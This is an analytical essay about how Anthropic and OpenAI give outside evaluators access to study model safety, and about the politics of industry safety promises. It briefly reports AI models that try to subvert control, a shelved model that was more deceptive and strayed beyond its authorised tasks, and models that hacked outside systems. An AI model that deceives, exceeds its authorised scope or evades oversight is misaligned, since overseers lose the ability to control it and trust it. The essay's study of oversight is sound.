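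| Evaluator and developer | Access | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards |
| METR at Anthropic | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Published assessments of risks, incidents and practices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data and records, for six people over four months | Two public reports on whether models try to subvert control |
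| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A search for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | A review of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

#### Access

The developers differ most in how much they let evaluators see. METR has six researchers at Anthropic with roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks.

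OpenAI bases each outside evaluator's access on the question being studied. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for a team that will look for subversion in training, tests and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes work limited to tests carried out after a model's main training, including tests for deception and manipulation. METR will choose its own priorities, but only within the training run that it and OpenAI have agreed on.

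The length of a visit matters too. Suppose serious problems arise at a developer at random, about once a year on average. The chance that at least one arises during a visit is 11 per cent for a six-week visit, 28 per cent for four months and 63 per cent for a year. Visitors can also find older problems in the records, but only if they have access to the relevant ones.

#### Publication

The two developers' rules on publication are more similar. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

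OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, according to its statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI's principles also allow the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

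Anthropic's promise of narrow removals does not fully match METR's recent experience. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms for this work may have differed from those for METR's embedded team.

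Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers can therefore see that Anthropic uses embedded evaluators and what METR concluded, but not most of the evidence that convinced METR. Embedded evaluation gives the public a more independent judgment, but it does less to prevent a cascade among developers than full disclosure would.

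METR can still disagree in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic made a filing about its threshold for automated research, but the dates alone do not show whether METR's view influenced it.

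#### Payment and independence

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It thinks the money should come from a pool or a government, but says it is paying because neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but its extensive business ties still give it reasons to avoid offending Anthropic.

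METR is more independent of the companies it assesses. It says it relies on donations, refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies, which they could withdraw.

Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

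### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the pilot far short of the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. He points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a later agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's promise. He fears that the company is retreating from the promise, but hopes that the pilot will lead to wider access.

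The critics' best argument is that if OpenAI and an assessor agree in advance on what to examine, the assessor may never see a problem in a part of the company that both overlooked. An employee might notice it in a meeting or hear about it over lunch. Anthropic says one purpose of embedded evaluation is to find a company's blind spots.

OpenAI says assessors get what each evaluation needs, including "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Those resources include unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. On the day of the announcement, Altman said at a conference that outside opinions on safety would become increasingly important. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may intend to widen access later.

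There are reasonable arguments for starting with a limited pilot. Each additional person with broad access gives thieves another possible route to model weights. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, although the key worked only for public models and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Assigning each organisation a separate question may also produce more useful findings than asking all of them to look at everything. But the pilot still does not provide the employee-level access that Altman promised.

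OpenAI probably copied its promise of employee-level access from Anthropic. It endorsed Anthropic's measure on the day Anthropic proposed it, and Altman adopted Anthropic's unusual standard of access. But when OpenAI wrote its own rules, it chose something narrower, which suggests that it would not have promised employee-level access without Anthropic's example. It is less clear whether OpenAI copied the pilot, because it had worked with METR and Apollo before and might have invited them to do more anyway.

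OpenAI announced its pilot 65 days after Altman's promise, but the delay is weak evidence of reluctance because contracts, security checks and office space all take time. Even Anthropic, which came up with the idea and already knew the organization well, took 33 days to begin giving METR access.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft is not on the list.

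The accord calls for four layers of control on frontier models. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should then receive reports from all of them and ensure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

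The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, but it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted the industry to police itself, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord makes copying harder to detect. Before September 29, a developer that brought in an outside evaluator might have been following Anthropic. Since then, any of the six signatories might do so to keep its own promise under the accord. The accord also requires less than Amodei asked for, because it calls for an outside evaluator but does not specify employee-like access. OpenAI's pilot could meet the accord's third layer without fulfilling Altman's promise, which may be why OpenAI mentioned only the accord.

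The other developers' actions are less clear. Google, Meta and xAI promised outside evaluation by signing the accord. METR says it had previously worked on pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not list xAI or Microsoft. Pilots from before September cannot be responses to Amodei's essay. Developers may also have made other arrangements with less publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore the only developers whose terms can be compared in any detail.

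### Steps that rivals had less reason to follow

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice than any of the endorsements required. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

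Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Anthropic released more models in November. These releases do not show that Anthropic ignored OpenAI's example, because OpenAI held back a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests, and a developer whose models pass has no reason to do the same.

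Launch dates are therefore weak evidence about copying. A developer would be copying if it withheld a model after good test results because a rival had withheld one, and refusing to follow if it released a model after results as bad as OpenAI's. Outsiders would need the test results to recognise either case. A pause in training is even harder to study, because a company can start and end one without visibly changing its products.

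Altman's decision to delay selling shares offers a clearer comparison. According to Basu, he said OpenAI would wait until it "could make confident safety decisions". Anthropic, whose leader had called for the slowdown, did not do the same. In a leaked prospectus, it described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose existential risks. However, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so waiting may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. Anthropic may also have thought it could keep its safety commitments as a public company.

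### Why promises spread faster than practice

| Step | Who moved first | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse slower development | Anthropic, September 12 | xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed within nine hours |
| Promise employee-like access for evaluators | Anthropic, September 12 | OpenAI promised the same that day |
| Give evaluators that access | Anthropic, by October 15 | OpenAI announced narrower pilots on November 16 |
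| Delay a sale of shares for safety reasons | OpenAI, September 12 | Anthropic continued preparing its own |
| Shelve a model that failed alignment tests | OpenAI, reported September 28 | Unclear, since rivals' test results are mostly private |

Developers promised more than they carried out, but they may have been sincere. Differences in the adoption threshold, which is a measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent, can explain the gap.

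Suppose a developer puts the chance of a hazard at 20 per cent and would lose $100 million if it were real. A public endorsement might cost $1 million in lost freedom, which gives a threshold of 1 per cent. A limited pilot might cost $15 million, and employee-like access $30 million because of the extra security risk. If each were equally effective, their thresholds would be 15 and 30 per cent, so the developer would endorse the idea, run the pilot and put off the wider access. In practice, the pilot would probably prevent less harm, which would raise its threshold.

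Political pressure can make an endorsement even easier to give. If agreeing with Amodei reduced the chance of a harsh law, a developer might gain from agreeing, regardless of what it thought about the danger. Four endorsements in nine hours are therefore weak evidence that four developers had judged the danger to be serious.

Coordination explains the accord better than it explains the September 12 posts. The companies signed one text on the same day, much as Anthropic and OpenAI later issued a joint statement on cryptography. On September 12, the leaders wrote separate short posts over nine hours, and Hassabis expressed reservations about the details. They could have discussed the essay in advance, but a planned joint announcement would probably have been more uniform.

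The endorsements are consistent with both private evidence and public pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had break-ins of their own to consider. According to a New York Times report that Basu describes, OpenAI's staff had also raised concerns before the summer, and executives brushed them aside months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, private warnings alone had not been enough to change the company's course. Public incidents, political pressure or rivals' statements may have changed what its leaders were willing to do, and all three came within a few weeks.

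Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. If fear of regulation were the whole explanation, developers should have lost interest once the White House accepted self-regulation on September 29. OpenAI's limited pilot partly fits this prediction, since it met the accord's terms but not the earlier promise. Anthropic's agreement with METR does not fit, because it was announced 16 days after the accord and went well beyond what the accord required.

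#### The suspicion of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, offered a more cynical explanation. On the night of September 12, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop". *Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors.

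The theory that the companies only wanted to influence voters in the November elections has not held up well. METR published its findings about Anthropic two days after the elections, and OpenAI announced its evaluators almost two weeks after them. Companies with only that motive would have had little reason to continue after the vote.

Sacks's test for regulatory capture is less useful, because a developer that refuses to slow down alone may fear that its rivals will get ahead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Slowing down would not rule out capture either, since a large developer could voluntarily accept an expensive safeguard and then ask the government to require it of everyone. Sacks seemed satisfied by the accord and later wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

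The cost of complying with any evaluation rule would reveal more about large developers' motives. Anthropic's expected investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, which few small developers could match. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months to pay for all its work, including research and assessments at several companies. If large developers pressed for a law that only an arrangement like Accenture's could satisfy, regulatory capture would become a more plausible motive. A rule that small developers could meet with a few visiting researchers would give large developers much less of an advantage.
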